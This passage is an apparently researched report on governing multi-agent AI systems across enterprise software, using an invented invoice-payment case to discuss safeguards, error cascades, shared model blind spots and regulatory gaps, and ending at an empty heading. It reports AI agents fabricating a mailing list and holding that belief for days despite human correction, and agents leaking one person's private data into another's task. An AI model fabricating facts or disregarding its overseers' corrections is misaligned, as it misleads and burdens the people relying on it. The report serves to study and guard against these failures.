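# Governing multi-agent AI systems that work across enterprise applications

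## What are these systems, and what does an auditor ask about them?

An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act through a tool, observe the result and repeat. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge. Companies now connect agents to enterprise applications, meaning business software such as email, customer records, finance or personnel systems, each with its own data, users and permissions. Governing a multi-agent system that works across these applications means establishing who decides what the agents may do together and who is accountable for the result. This is harder than governing one agent, largely because companies tend to grant permissions to each agent separately, while harm can come from a sequence of steps across several agents.

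### How an agent works and what it can reach

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It needs other software to open a ledger or send a payment. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Australia's Gradient Institute for the country's industry department, divides this software into a harness and a scaffold. The harness runs a loop that turns the model's output, such as a request to look up an invoice, into an action, then feeds the result back to the model as new input. It can contain a checkpoint, where the loop stops until a person agrees to continue. The scaffold gives the model resources such as tools, files, web access and memory.

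Reid and colleagues treat the loop as the defining feature of an agent, so a program that sends one question to a model and prints the answer does not count as one. The loop matters to an auditor because it lets an agent try another route when the first one fails, so two runs of the same task can follow different execution paths. An execution path is the sequence of steps that agents take on a task, including tool calls and the work they pass to one another.

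Most business software has a programming interface, a fixed list of requests that other programs can send, such as "return this customer's record" or "create this payment". A connector packages these requests as ready-made tools, so a company can connect an agent to its email or finance system with little or no new code. Some agents can also use the software's ordinary screens, clicking and typing as a person would.

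An agent may log in to an application with a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. It may instead use the login of the employee it is working for, in which case it can often do whatever the employee can do, and the application's log may show only the employee's name. Some platforms give each agent its own identity. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* (2026) describes this arrangement for the agents that Microsoft hosts. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. Delegation is the passing of that authority from a principal to an agent, or from one agent to another.

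Agents affect each other through two kinds of link. The obvious kind is the handoff, in which one agent passes work or information to another. An agent that divides a task and assigns the parts is an orchestrator. In Microsoft's running example, business users ask an orchestrator questions, and it checks that each request is in scope and delegates it to specialist agents. The specialists query company data through tools or run code in an isolated environment. A handoff can be a structured record with named fields or a paragraph of prose.

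In the less obvious kind of link, the agents exchange no messages. One agent writes to a file, a calendar or a customer record, and another later reads the entry and acts on it. Reid and colleagues count this as a link too, and note that it can arise when agents working for different employees use the same document or codebase. Because nobody has to design these links, a company can be running a multi-agent system without having decided to build one, and the links may not appear on any diagram. Two running copies of the same agent also count as two agents, since each has its own context. Links can extend outside the company if a customer or supplier brings its own agent.

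### An overdue invoice

Both kinds of link appear in this invented case. An employee asks an assistant agent to pay an overdue invoice. The assistant finds new bank details for the supplier in one of her emails. It passes them to a supplier-records agent, which updates the supplier's entry. The assistant then passes the invoice to a payments agent, which has permission to release up to $10,000 at a time. The payments agent reads the bank details from the updated entry and pays $8,400.

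Each agent kept to its permissions. The assistant may read the employee's email and pass on tasks, the supplier-records agent may edit supplier records, and $8,400 is comfortably under the limit. But company policy forbids paying to newly changed bank details without a call to the supplier, and nobody called. It makes no difference to that finding whether the email was genuine. (If it was a forgery, the company has also paid a thief.)

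The software's $10,000 limit would have stopped a payment of $12,000, but the rule about calling was only in a policy document, and nothing along the execution path enforced it. The limit is a safeguard, while the rule is part of governance. Governance covers who makes decisions and who answers for them, including who in the finance department wrote the rule, who chose $10,000 and who now has to explain the payment. A safeguard, which auditors usually call a control, is a measure that prevents a failure, limits its damage or helps to undo it. A company can have plenty of governance on paper and still lack the safeguard needed to enforce a particular decision.

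Reid and colleagues sort safeguards by where they act between a risky condition and the eventual harm. Preventive safeguards act before the failure. One example is a runtime policy check, which runs outside the agent and allows, blocks or escalates a proposed action before it happens. In the invoice case, it could hold every payment to recently changed bank details until someone has recorded a call. Another is segregation of duties, the old accounting rule that no single actor may both start and complete a sensitive transaction.

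Recovery safeguards detect a failure once it is under way and limit the loss. For instance, an alert might prompt the finance team to ask the bank to recall the $8,400. Assurance means checking that the preventive and recovery safeguards work, for example by entering a fake change of bank details to see whether it triggers the hold. Foundational safeguards are the identities, logs and shared records that the others rely on. If three agents share one service account, an investigator may be unable to tell which of them edited the supplier's entry.

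The stakes determine which of these a company needs, and Reid and colleagues deliberately prescribe no fixed set. A failure rate that is tolerable in an agent that books meeting rooms would be alarming in one that moves money.

### Three audit questions, and three meanings of "approved"

An auditor who looks into the payment asks who approved this behaviour, under what conditions, and with which safeguards.

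The answers depend on what "this behaviour" refers to. If it means that the payments agent released $8,400, the answers come easily and sound reassuring. The finance department approved payments of up to $10,000, and that limit was the safeguard. If it means that a group of agents took bank details from an email and sent money to that account, quite possibly nobody ever considered the behaviour, in which case nobody approved it, set conditions for it or chose a safeguard with it in mind. The second description is the one that matters to the company, and a file of separate permissions for each agent does not cover it.

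To answer these questions, an auditor also needs attribution, which means establishing which agents caused an outcome and which principals are accountable for it. Reid and colleagues observe that this is mostly a matter of record keeping when there is a single agent. With several agents, an investigator may have to reconstruct the chain of events afterwards, and sometimes no single step is at fault.

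"Approved" is a slippery word as well, because companies use it for three different acts:

- Approval to deploy is a decision that a system may go into use. A committee reads the test results for the payments agent and signs.
- Authority to act is a standing permission. The payments agent may release up to $10,000 at a time on behalf of the finance department, until someone changes or withdraws that permission.
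- Consent to one action comes from human review, in which a person sees a particular proposed action (this amount, to this account) and allows or refuses it.

A company approves a system for deployment before the system has encountered most of the situations it will face. Authority to act covers a class of actions, most of which nobody has considered individually. Only consent to a single action concerns the payment that actually took place, and it takes the most effort to obtain because a person has to stop and read each time. In the invoice case, the company had approved all three agents for use and given each of them its authority. Nobody consented to sending $8,400 to the new account, unless the employee's original request counts, and she made it without having seen the new bank details.

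### How common are these systems?

Deliberate handoffs between agents in different business functions, like those in the invoice case, still seem uncommon. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found that organisations had several agents but rarely designed them to work together. The main exceptions were coding tools that start worker agents for parts of a task, and some customer-service systems in which one agent routes a query to another. Their report thanks only ten people for advice on industry practice, so it reflects the views of a few well-placed insiders and can't be used to estimate how common such coordination is.

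*AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), from Deloitte, a consultancy that sells help with such projects, covers a survey of 501 senior people at US organisations between April and June 2026. Of these, 15% said they had scaled, orchestrated multi-agent use in place, and many of those systems did low-risk, low-return work. Every organisation in the sample was already at least piloting agents, so the share among all companies is presumably lower. *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026), from the research firm Forrester, similarly reports that about three-quarters of enterprise leaders say they are adopting agents, but few have them in meaningful production, and scaled multi-agent systems are "rarer still".

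Other evidence suggests wider use, but it comes from companies with a commercial interest. Salesforce, which sells agents and the software that connects them, surveyed 1,050 IT leaders and reported an average of 12 agents per organisation, half of them working in isolation, which would put the other half in multi-agent systems. However, Salesforce counted agents, while Deloitte counted organisations with use at scale, so a few heavy users could account for much of the gap. In October 2026 Microsoft wrote that its work with customers had taken multiple enterprise multi-agent systems into production in many countries, but it gave no count. Its generalised example is an assistant that answers business users' questions, rather than one that changes bank details and pays invoices.

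*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful study of how companies build agents, though it is already a year old. It draws on interviews with 20 development teams and a survey of practitioners about 86 systems in production or pilot use, conducted between April and November 2025. People were the main users of 92.5% of the systems, and other software, including other agents, was the main user of the rest. Most of the systems (68%) ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Agents have become much more capable since then, so these proportions may well have shifted. More than one model was used in 59% of the systems, but this doesn't show that those systems had multiple agents, because a single agent can call several models.

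All of these figures cover systems that were built deliberately. They probably leave out agents that interact by accident, for example through a supplier's record. Such interactions should become more common simply because companies are running more agents.

Surveys of readiness agree that governance lags behind use. In Deloitte's 2026 *State of AI in the Enterprise*, about 80% of organisations lacked mature governance for agents. Deloitte's examples of such governance are fairly close to what the three audit questions require: clear boundaries between decisions an agent may take alone and those that need human approval, real-time monitoring, and audit trails. The survey covered 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, according to GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents*.

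The accounting and consulting firm EY released a newer survey on December 3, 2026 (EY, 2026). EY also has a commercial interest, since its *Know Your AI* (2023) advertises its services in AI accountability. With the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, it questioned 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, and 21% let agents initiate financial transactions, as the payments agent does in the invoice case. Only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents. In the past year, 99% had at least one problem or near miss that needed intervention, but EY did not ask how serious these were, and with a share that high, many must have been minor.

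A third survey bears on who approved what. The research firm Vanson Bourne polled 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and 37% said AI had created confusion about who owns a decision (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). The article names no sponsor, though it quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy. The questions covered five categories of AI, from chatbots to process automation, so the 37% figure does not reflect agents alone.

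Among the 6% of organisations in EY's survey with the fuller safeguards, 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the others, EconoTimes reports. This complicates the picture of governance lagging behind use, but the survey cannot show whether the safeguards or the willingness came first. Good monitoring may make leaders comfortable with fewer sign-offs, or the companies keenest on autonomous agents may also buy the most monitoring.

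## What can go wrong when every agent keeps to its permissions?

In the invoice case, each agent stayed within its permissions, but the company still broke its own policy. This kind of failure is older than language models. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on the role of human judgment in autonomous systems, notes that interacting controllers can cause accidents even when every component works as designed, so checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system.

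Reid and colleagues describe five failures that can arise even when every agent keeps to its permissions and one company runs them all. None of them requires an attacker or a stolen password. Agents can misread each other's handoffs, pass one agent's error down the line, or settle on a wrong answer as a group. One person's data can turn up in another person's task, and what the agents collectively treat as true can drift away from the facts.

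### Misread handoffs

An agent works from its context, the text the model is given, and a handoff passes on only a small part of that text. When a detail is missing, the receiving agent often fills in a plausible value instead of asking. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes an accurate sentence about the trip to a booking agent, which assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

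The best-known measurement comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), which identified 14 types of failure from 150 traces, or records of individual runs. Human annotators agreed closely, with a κ of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers then used a language model to help label more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. The failures fell into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result.

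Reid and colleagues attribute about one in three failures to misalignment between agents. This category includes agents that strayed from the task, withheld information another agent needed, failed to ask for clarification, or acted against their own stated reasoning. Because the figure is a share of failures, it doesn't measure how often handoffs go wrong.

The frameworks also had a common orchestrator and workspace, which many companies' agents lack. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents with separate principals and private information, and identifies failures that have no counterpart on Cemri and colleagues' list. Some entries on that list, such as a lost conversation history, no longer apply when each agent keeps its own context. A finance agent and a personnel agent in the same company probably fall somewhere between these two setups.

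*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) sorted the failures of agents that had to solve puzzles together, and many involved agents that could have asked a question but didn't. In one of the largest clusters, with 109 cases, agents made a move without confirming the layout. Another 78 cases involved incomplete descriptions of an object's attributes. These counts are rough, because the four experts who judged whether agents had established the facts agreed only loosely (κ = 0.398).

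### What a schema catches

The main safeguard against misread handoffs is the structured handoff. The sending agent fills in a form with fixed fields, called a schema, and ordinary software checks the form before the next agent sees it. For the invoice, the form might look like this:

```
{
  "task": "pay_invoice",
  "invoice_id": "INV-2071",
  "supplier_id": "S-118",
  "amount_usd": 8400,
  "bank_details_source": "email",
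  "bank_details_changed_on": "2026-11-30",
  "supplier_call_id": null
}
```

The software can require every field to be present and the amount to be a number. It can also require that the call field not be empty if the bank details changed in the past 30 days. Here the call field is empty, so the software stops the handoff. If the assistant had instead written "please pay the attached $8,400 invoice from our usual supplier", nothing would have looked missing. The form also gives the company a fixed place to attach its logging.

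A schema checks the form of the data, though, not whether the data is true. The assistant could invent a call number, and the software would catch this only if it checked the number against the phone system. The assistant could also name a real supplier, but the wrong one. And the designer has to think of each field beforehand. One who never worried about changed bank details would not have asked for the date.

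*MASLab* (2025), a codebase for comparing multi-agent methods, examined how one system running on a small model failed on a set of difficult exam questions. Format errors, where the system never produced a usable answer, made up 53% of the failures, and wrong answers made up the other 47%. Format checks catch the format errors but not the wrong answers. Current models follow formats much better, so wrong answers in the correct format probably make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

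### Errors that pass down the line

An agent usually accepts another agent's output as correct. If one agent makes a mistake, the next will usually treat it as fact, and a later agent may base a well-formatted report on it.

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, traced such errors through three agents working in sequence. A planner answered first, an executor saw that answer and gave its own, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak ran 673 multiple-choice questions through eight arrangements of three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and recorded which agent introduced or repaired each error. The planner mattered most. On AGIEval, a set of standardised exam questions, Gemini's first answer was wrong 7% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-4o's.

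Reid and colleagues cite this study for the claim that later agents correct only a small fraction of earlier errors. Barrak reports repair rates of 1% to 10%, but these appear to be shares of all questions, including those with nothing to repair. On AGIEval, the pipelines that began with GPT-4o went from 213 wrong first answers to about 84 wrong final ones, so later agents must have fixed at least 60% of the errors. The pipelines that began with Gemini went from 58 wrong answers to about 57. Later agents could spot many of the weaker first agent's mistakes but missed most of the stronger one's.

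Barrak also compared loose pipelines with ones that used structured handoffs. With structured handoffs, three copies of Claude rose from 61% to 98% on programming questions, but no arrangement gained more than four points on logic questions. The large gain is hard to attribute to the handoffs, because Claude's first answer in the structured pipelines was already right 96% of the time, before any handoff. Claude scored only 54% when it answered the same questions alone. A difference in the prompts, or in how the software read the answers, would explain that gap better. The case for structured handoffs rests more on the reasoning in the invoice example than on this experiment.

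An orchestrator that reviews other agents' work can also limit the spread of errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four team designs across 260 configurations, keeping tools, prompts and computing budget equal. It reports that teams of independent agents, whose answers a program simply joined, amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams under an orchestrator.

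These figures estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused, so a figure of 17 does not mean 17 times as many mistakes. Measured by failed tasks, error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. Independent teams succeeded on 37% of tasks and single agents on 47%. The amplification figure no longer helped to predict performance once the researchers controlled for other aspects of coordination, such as efficiency. The evidence therefore modestly favours checking the agents' work before combining it.

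Reid and colleagues suggest several safeguards against cascades. The most direct is to compare the final output with the user's original request, because each agent may do its part correctly and the combined result may still not complete the task. A company can also check for implausible values at each handoff, and save checkpoints so that it can return the agents to their state before the error.

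### Five handoffs at 98%

Steps that each look excellent in testing can still produce many failures when combined. If a task passes through five handoffs that each succeed 98% of the time, and failures are independent and nobody repairs them, the whole task succeeds about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). A company that runs 1,000 such tasks a month would see about 96 failures.

The real figure may be worse, because a failure counts against the 98% only if somebody notices it. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that 75% of failures were silent, meaning the system finished without an error message but returned something plausible and unusable. If a company takes its 98% from incident logs, and the logs miss failures at that rate, then the true failure rate is 8% rather than 2%. At 92% reliability per handoff, five handoffs in a row all succeed only 66% of the time. When an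 error goes undetected, the next agent can also do harm by working reliably. A payments agent that follows its instructions 98% of the time will send money to the wrong account 98% of the time if it receives the wrong account number.

Running all five agents on the same model also changes the calculation, because they will tend to fail on the same tasks. This helps the chain slightly, since the failures are concentrated in fewer tasks and the overall success rate lies somewhere between 90% and 98%. But it makes an agent that checks the others' work less effective. Suppose a reviewing agent catches 90% of the errors that an unrelated model makes, which would cut a 2% error rate to 0.2%. If it has the same blind spots as the agent it reviews and catches only 40%, the error rate is 1.2%, six times what the company planned for.

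### False consensus

How much models share blind spots therefore matters a good deal, and companies often assume they don't. A common design has several agents answer the same question and takes the majority answer. If three agents each err independently on 10% of cases, the majority is wrong on about 3%. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong on 10%, so the company pays for three agents and gets the accuracy of one.

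Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the overlap on two public leaderboards. They took pairs of models, looked only at the questions that both got wrong, and asked how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. For 71 models on one leaderboard this was 60%, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. For 349 models on the other it was 42%, against 13% by chance. (Reid and colleagues attach the 60% to all of the more than 350 models, but it belongs to the smaller set.)

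Buying from a second vendor helped only slightly, since two models from the same vendor agreed on errors 2 to 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs from different vendors. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so upgrading every agent to a better model may reduce mistakes but also make the agents less likely to catch each other's.

When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In a test on questions of Colombian law, reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

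Agents can also talk each other into a mistake. Developers train models to be agreeable to the person they are talking to, and in a group this can turn into deference to the other agents' apparent views. Reid and colleagues cite experiments that found substantial conformity across leading models. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting exercise in which one round of peer criticism suppressed a correct minority view. This was a single case, but it should concern anyone who adds a discussion round to make a decision safer.

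The safeguards against conformity are simple. A company can have each agent answer before it sees the others' answers, vary the order in which agents speak, and instruct one agent to dissent. Shorter discussions also help, because agreement tends to build over several rounds. These safeguards don't address shared blind spots, since agents that answer separately will still make the mistake they share. To catch it, a company needs a different kind of check, such as a lookup in the supplier's own records or a review by a person who knows the case.

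### One person's data in another person's task

Suppose an employee tells a personnel agent that she will be away on Tuesday for surgery. Later her manager asks the same agent who can cover Tuesday's shift, and it replies that the employee is unavailable because of her surgery. The agent is allowed to read the leave request and to answer questions about shifts, but it has no reliable way to track who is entitled to know what.

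Reid and colleagues trace this partly to training. Most models learn from conversations with a single user, where they can mention anything in the context. A model that serves several principals in one context has to keep their information separate by itself. Handoffs written in prose make this harder, because the next agent can't tell which details the sender meant to include.

In a 2024 study by Mireshghallah and colleagues, which Reid and colleagues cite, models asked to summarise meetings with several participants leaked private information about 40% of the time, even when the prompt contained explicit privacy instructions. Those models are now well out of date, so the figure is a poor guide to how current ones would behave. But Reid and colleagues also cite work from April 2026 which found that models become substantially worse at withholding information as an interaction gets longer,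 so a short test before deployment will tend to understate the problem.

Telling an agent to keep a secret is a weak safeguard, and it is better not to give the agent the secret. Context isolation means starting each task, and each principal's work, with a fresh context that holds only the data for that task. The agent that plans Tuesday's shifts would receive a list of who is available and never see the leave requests. Where an agent has to pass on sensitive data, it can handle a placeholder such as "ACCOUNT_1" instead, and a separate program fills in the real value only after checking that the recipient may see it. But the agent can't reason about a value it can't see, so it won't notice, for example, that the account is in an unexpected country.

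### A mailing list that never existed

A wrong belief can also remain in the files and memories that agents share after the conversation that produced it has ended. The best-documented example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment by AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage. The experiment gives AI agents from several companies their own computers, along with email, shared files and a group chat, and sets them open-ended goals.

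In May 2025, four AI agents were working to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how o3, for no apparent reason, invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the story's title. When the agents saw a file with the right name in the shared folder, they took it as evidence that the list was real.

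All four agents spent four days looking for the contents of the list, even though several people told them repeatedly that it had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with a list of the agents plus the help desk. Sonnet's version added three venues it had written to, and o3 eventually added some San Francisco media outlets. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that each agent lost more than eight hours. The agents ran for about two hours a day at the time, so this was roughly all of their working time over those days.

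Accounts differ on how it ended. According to AI Digest, the agents gave up and recognised that the list had never existed, while Reid and colleagues write that a human stepped in. Some version of the belief seems to have persisted. In a message in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, staff told the agents that no sign-up responses had been lost. They said the agents remembered a loss only because one of them had probably made it up and all of them had then written it to memory. The event took place in a park on June 18, and 23 people came.

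The agents were allowed to create files, read them and send messages, so every action here was within their permissions. The team also mixed models from three companies, which is the usual advice for avoiding shared blind spots, but this didn't help because the false belief spread through a file and through memory. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains why memory spreads false beliefs so easily. Within a session, an agent can check a doubtful claim against its log of actions, but after several rounds of summarising, only the conclusion remains, and the next agent accepts it as fact.

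The safeguard that fits best is provenance, a label on each shared record that shows who created it and on what evidence. A label reading "Created by Sonnet at o3's request, no source" would have exposed the problem. In the invoice case, the supplier's entry could read "bank details from an email, not confirmed", and the payments agent's software could refuse to use unconfirmed details. Agents can also re-check important facts against an outside source at set intervals. This is easy for a supplier's phone number but would have been awkward for the mailing list.

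Tekofsky warns against generalising from the Village, which shows that something can happen but not how often. AI Digest later removed o3 for repeatedly spreading false information, and the newer GPT-5.2 had not shown the same habit by the end of 2025. A model that invents less starts fewer of these episodes, but it may not be better at doubting a file that another agent has left behind. Most conformity tests don't measure this. Reid and colleagues note that they measure how easily an agent adopts a wrong belief, not how firmly it holds on to it afterwards.

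### When one agent, or none, will do

All five failures become less likely with fewer handoffs, and many tasks don't seem to need several agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average across all their tasks and team designs, but the results varied widely. On financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations in parallel, teams under an orchestrator did 81% better. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the last, every team design did worse, by 39% to 70%. On common office tasks, the results ranged from 11% worse to 6% better.

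Teams also tended to stop improving results once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and today's are considerably stronger, so if the pattern holds, a single agent should now be enough for more kinds of work. The study gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets, which put teams at a disadvantage, so a company willing to pay for more computation may get more out of them. Smaller comparisons found similar results. When AI Digest gave some of the Village's goals to one agent, that agent was typically about as effective as the whole group. In Barrak's experiment, three copies of Gemini in a structured pipeline beat one Gemini by at most about one percentage point, and structured pipelines generally cost two to three times as much as single models.

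For a routine task, even one agent may be more than the company needs. Reid and colleagues, citing advice from Anthropic, recommend first considering a fixed workflow, in which ordinary software sets the order of the steps and calls a language model only where it needs one. A workflow for the invoice would use a model to read the supplier's name, the amount and the bank details. The program would then compare the details with the supplier's record, queue any mismatch for a phone call, and pay the rest. Because the program decides when a call is needed, the model can't skip it.

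Merging the three agents in the invoice case into one would be worse. There would be no handoffs to misread, but a single agent could then read the email, change the supplier's record and release the money, which is the combination that segregation of duties exists to prevent. The fixed workflow avoids both problems, as long as somebody can write down the steps in advance. That is realistic for paying invoices, but much less so for finding out why a customer's deliveries keep going astray, because each step depends on the result of the last one.

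## Why do existing governance frameworks fit interacting agents poorly?

Most governance frameworks suit fixed workflows better than groups of interacting agents. An auditor can check a fixed workflow for paying invoices against a list of its steps, but there is no such list for a group of agents working out why a customer's deliveries keep going astray. To varying degrees, the frameworks assume that a system has a fixed boundary, that someone can list its activities in advance, and that it behaves the same way each time. They also tend to assume that one owner is responsible for the system, and that the system is safe if each of its parts passes a check.

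The frameworks themselves are often more flexible than this, and several mention interactions between systems. Much of the problem comes from how companies apply them. A company that gives each agent its own record, owner and assessment can follow most of these frameworks closely and still miss the payment in the invoice case.

### Where does the system end?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It has four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (describe a system and its setting), measure (test the system and track its risks) and manage (act on the findings). Mapping is meant to ensure that a system's intended purposes and expected settings are "understood and documented".

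NIST's definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover one agent or a whole group, so a company can map the invoice case in two ways. If it maps the assistant, the supplier-records agent and the payments agent separately, it gets three accurate descriptions, but probably none of them includes the fact that an email can redirect a payment. If it maps the whole process of paying a supplier, the missing phone call is fairly easy to spot. NIST warns that people in charge of one part of an AI system often can't see or control the other parts, which favours mapping the whole process. But when the only link between two agents is a supplier's record, there may be no project team to start the mapping.

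ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, has a similar gap. It sets requirements for a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews. Outside auditors can certify companies against the standard. The company has to "determine the boundaries and applicability" of that system, so a certificate can cover the finance department's agents and leave out the assistant that reads email.

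The standard also calls for new risk assessments at planned intervals and "when significant changes are proposed or occur". This works when a team proposes to connect two agents, but less well when an employee lets her assistant edit a shared spreadsheet that another agent reads, because nobody proposed a connection and the change looks trivial. A certificate shows that a company has a process for finding AI risks, but that process could still miss this one.

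### One provider, one intended purpose

The EU's AI Act divides most duties between two parties. A provider develops an AI system, or has somebody else develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit assessment. Paying invoices isn't one of the listed high-risk uses, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the agents in the invoice case.

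The provider's and deployer's duties both depend on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider assesses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of that use and writes instructions. The deployer follows the instructions and assigns oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". This division suits a product that does one job, but a company that connects agents from three vendors has three intended purposes and three sets of instructions, and no vendor has assessed the combination. The Act partly addresses this by making a company take on the provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, but the company still has to recognize that it has made such a change.

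Classifying agents one by one makes this harder to notice. The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only "a narrow procedural task", but it never exempts systems that profile people. Suppose one agent checks job applications for missing documents, a second confirms references, and a third offers interviews to the first ten applicants with complete files. Each task looks narrow, but together the agents decide who gets an interview, and a regulator could well treat them as one high-risk system. A company that assessed each agent separately may believe it has nothing to report.

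The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors that arise "due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems", and it requires providers to document how a system can interact with other AI systems. These provisions would help an assessor who already suspects a particular link, but each one covers a single system and its connections to others.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the National Law Review reports that the EU postponed them in a regulation that took effect on July 27. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment and credit assessment, from December 2, 2027. High-risk AI inside regulated products follows on August 2, 2028, according to *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*, a notice from Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's trade association.

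### Bank guidance that leaves agents out

Banks have long governed models that make consequential decisions. From 2011, large US banks did so under guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) contains language that would suit interacting agents well. It recommends assessing model risk "both individually and in aggregate". Aggregate risk includes "interactions and dependencies among models" and reliance on the same data or assumptions, so it would cover cases where one agent misreads what another passes to it, as well as problems that several agents miss for the same reason.

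However, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable safeguards through their own risk management. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. A bank that ignores it faces no supervisory criticism for that alone, though regulators can still act on violations of law and unsafe practices. The regulators said in the accompanying OCC bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

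The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the regulators left agents out because the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework, and that governance still applies to agents. The old methods are also hard to apply to agents in practice. Banks validate a model partly by comparing its estimates with later outcomes, such as predicted and actual loan defaults. A payments agent produces actions instead of estimates, and a payment can complete normally even if it goes to the wrong account.

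The OCC filled part of the gap on November 4, 2026, with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners that covers agents. (A September executive order made "super intelligence" the US government's term for artificial intelligence.) *Super Intelligence* suggests classifying risk by the consequences of failure, the amount of agency a bank hands over and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps to draft internal documents.

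According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may document who or what can invoke each agent and which data it can access, and may consider interdependencies when it classifies risk. In the invoice case, an examiner would only need to compare these records to see that one agent edits the supplier's entry and another reads it. But the OCC framework uses "may" and "could", and Morrison Foerster notes that it creates no new expectations or requirements for banks.

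### Why one test used to be enough

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies listed in the US to assess each year whether their internal controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, an outside auditor also gives an opinion. This framework is better suited than the others to boundaries between systems, because auditors can do a walkthrough, in which they trace one transaction from its origin, through every system it touches, to the company's accounts. A walkthrough of the overdue invoice would pass through all three agents.

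Auditors also consider whether several small weaknesses add up to a serious one. The US auditing standard AS 2201 defines a material weakness as "a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies" that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error in the accounts. This approach nearly fits the invoice case, but the standard only covers errors large enough to matter to investors. An $8,400 payment would be too small at most listed companies, though a gap that exposed every supplier payment might qualify.

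Variable behaviour is a bigger problem. AS 2201 describes entirely automated controls as "generally not subject to breakdowns due to human failure". Once an auditor has seen ordinary software block a payment over $10,000, they can reasonably expect the same result next time as long as nobody changes the program, so a single test may be enough.

An agent that judges whether a change of bank details looks suspicious is also automated, but it doesn't offer the same assurance. Agents may act differently on prompts that look identical, because of randomness in the model, differences in context or changes in their surroundings. The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) give this explanation in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026).

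If the agent misses 5% of suspicious changes, it will pass a single test 95% of the time. Auditors use larger samples, often 25 or more, for checks that people perform many times a day. But 25 passes in a row justify 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 11%, and lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure. The same arithmetic applies to people, but auditors can tolerate it partly because colleagues elsewhere in the process may notice a mistake, whereas agents often accept each other's output. An update to the model can also immediately make the test results out of date.

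### Signing off what nobody can list

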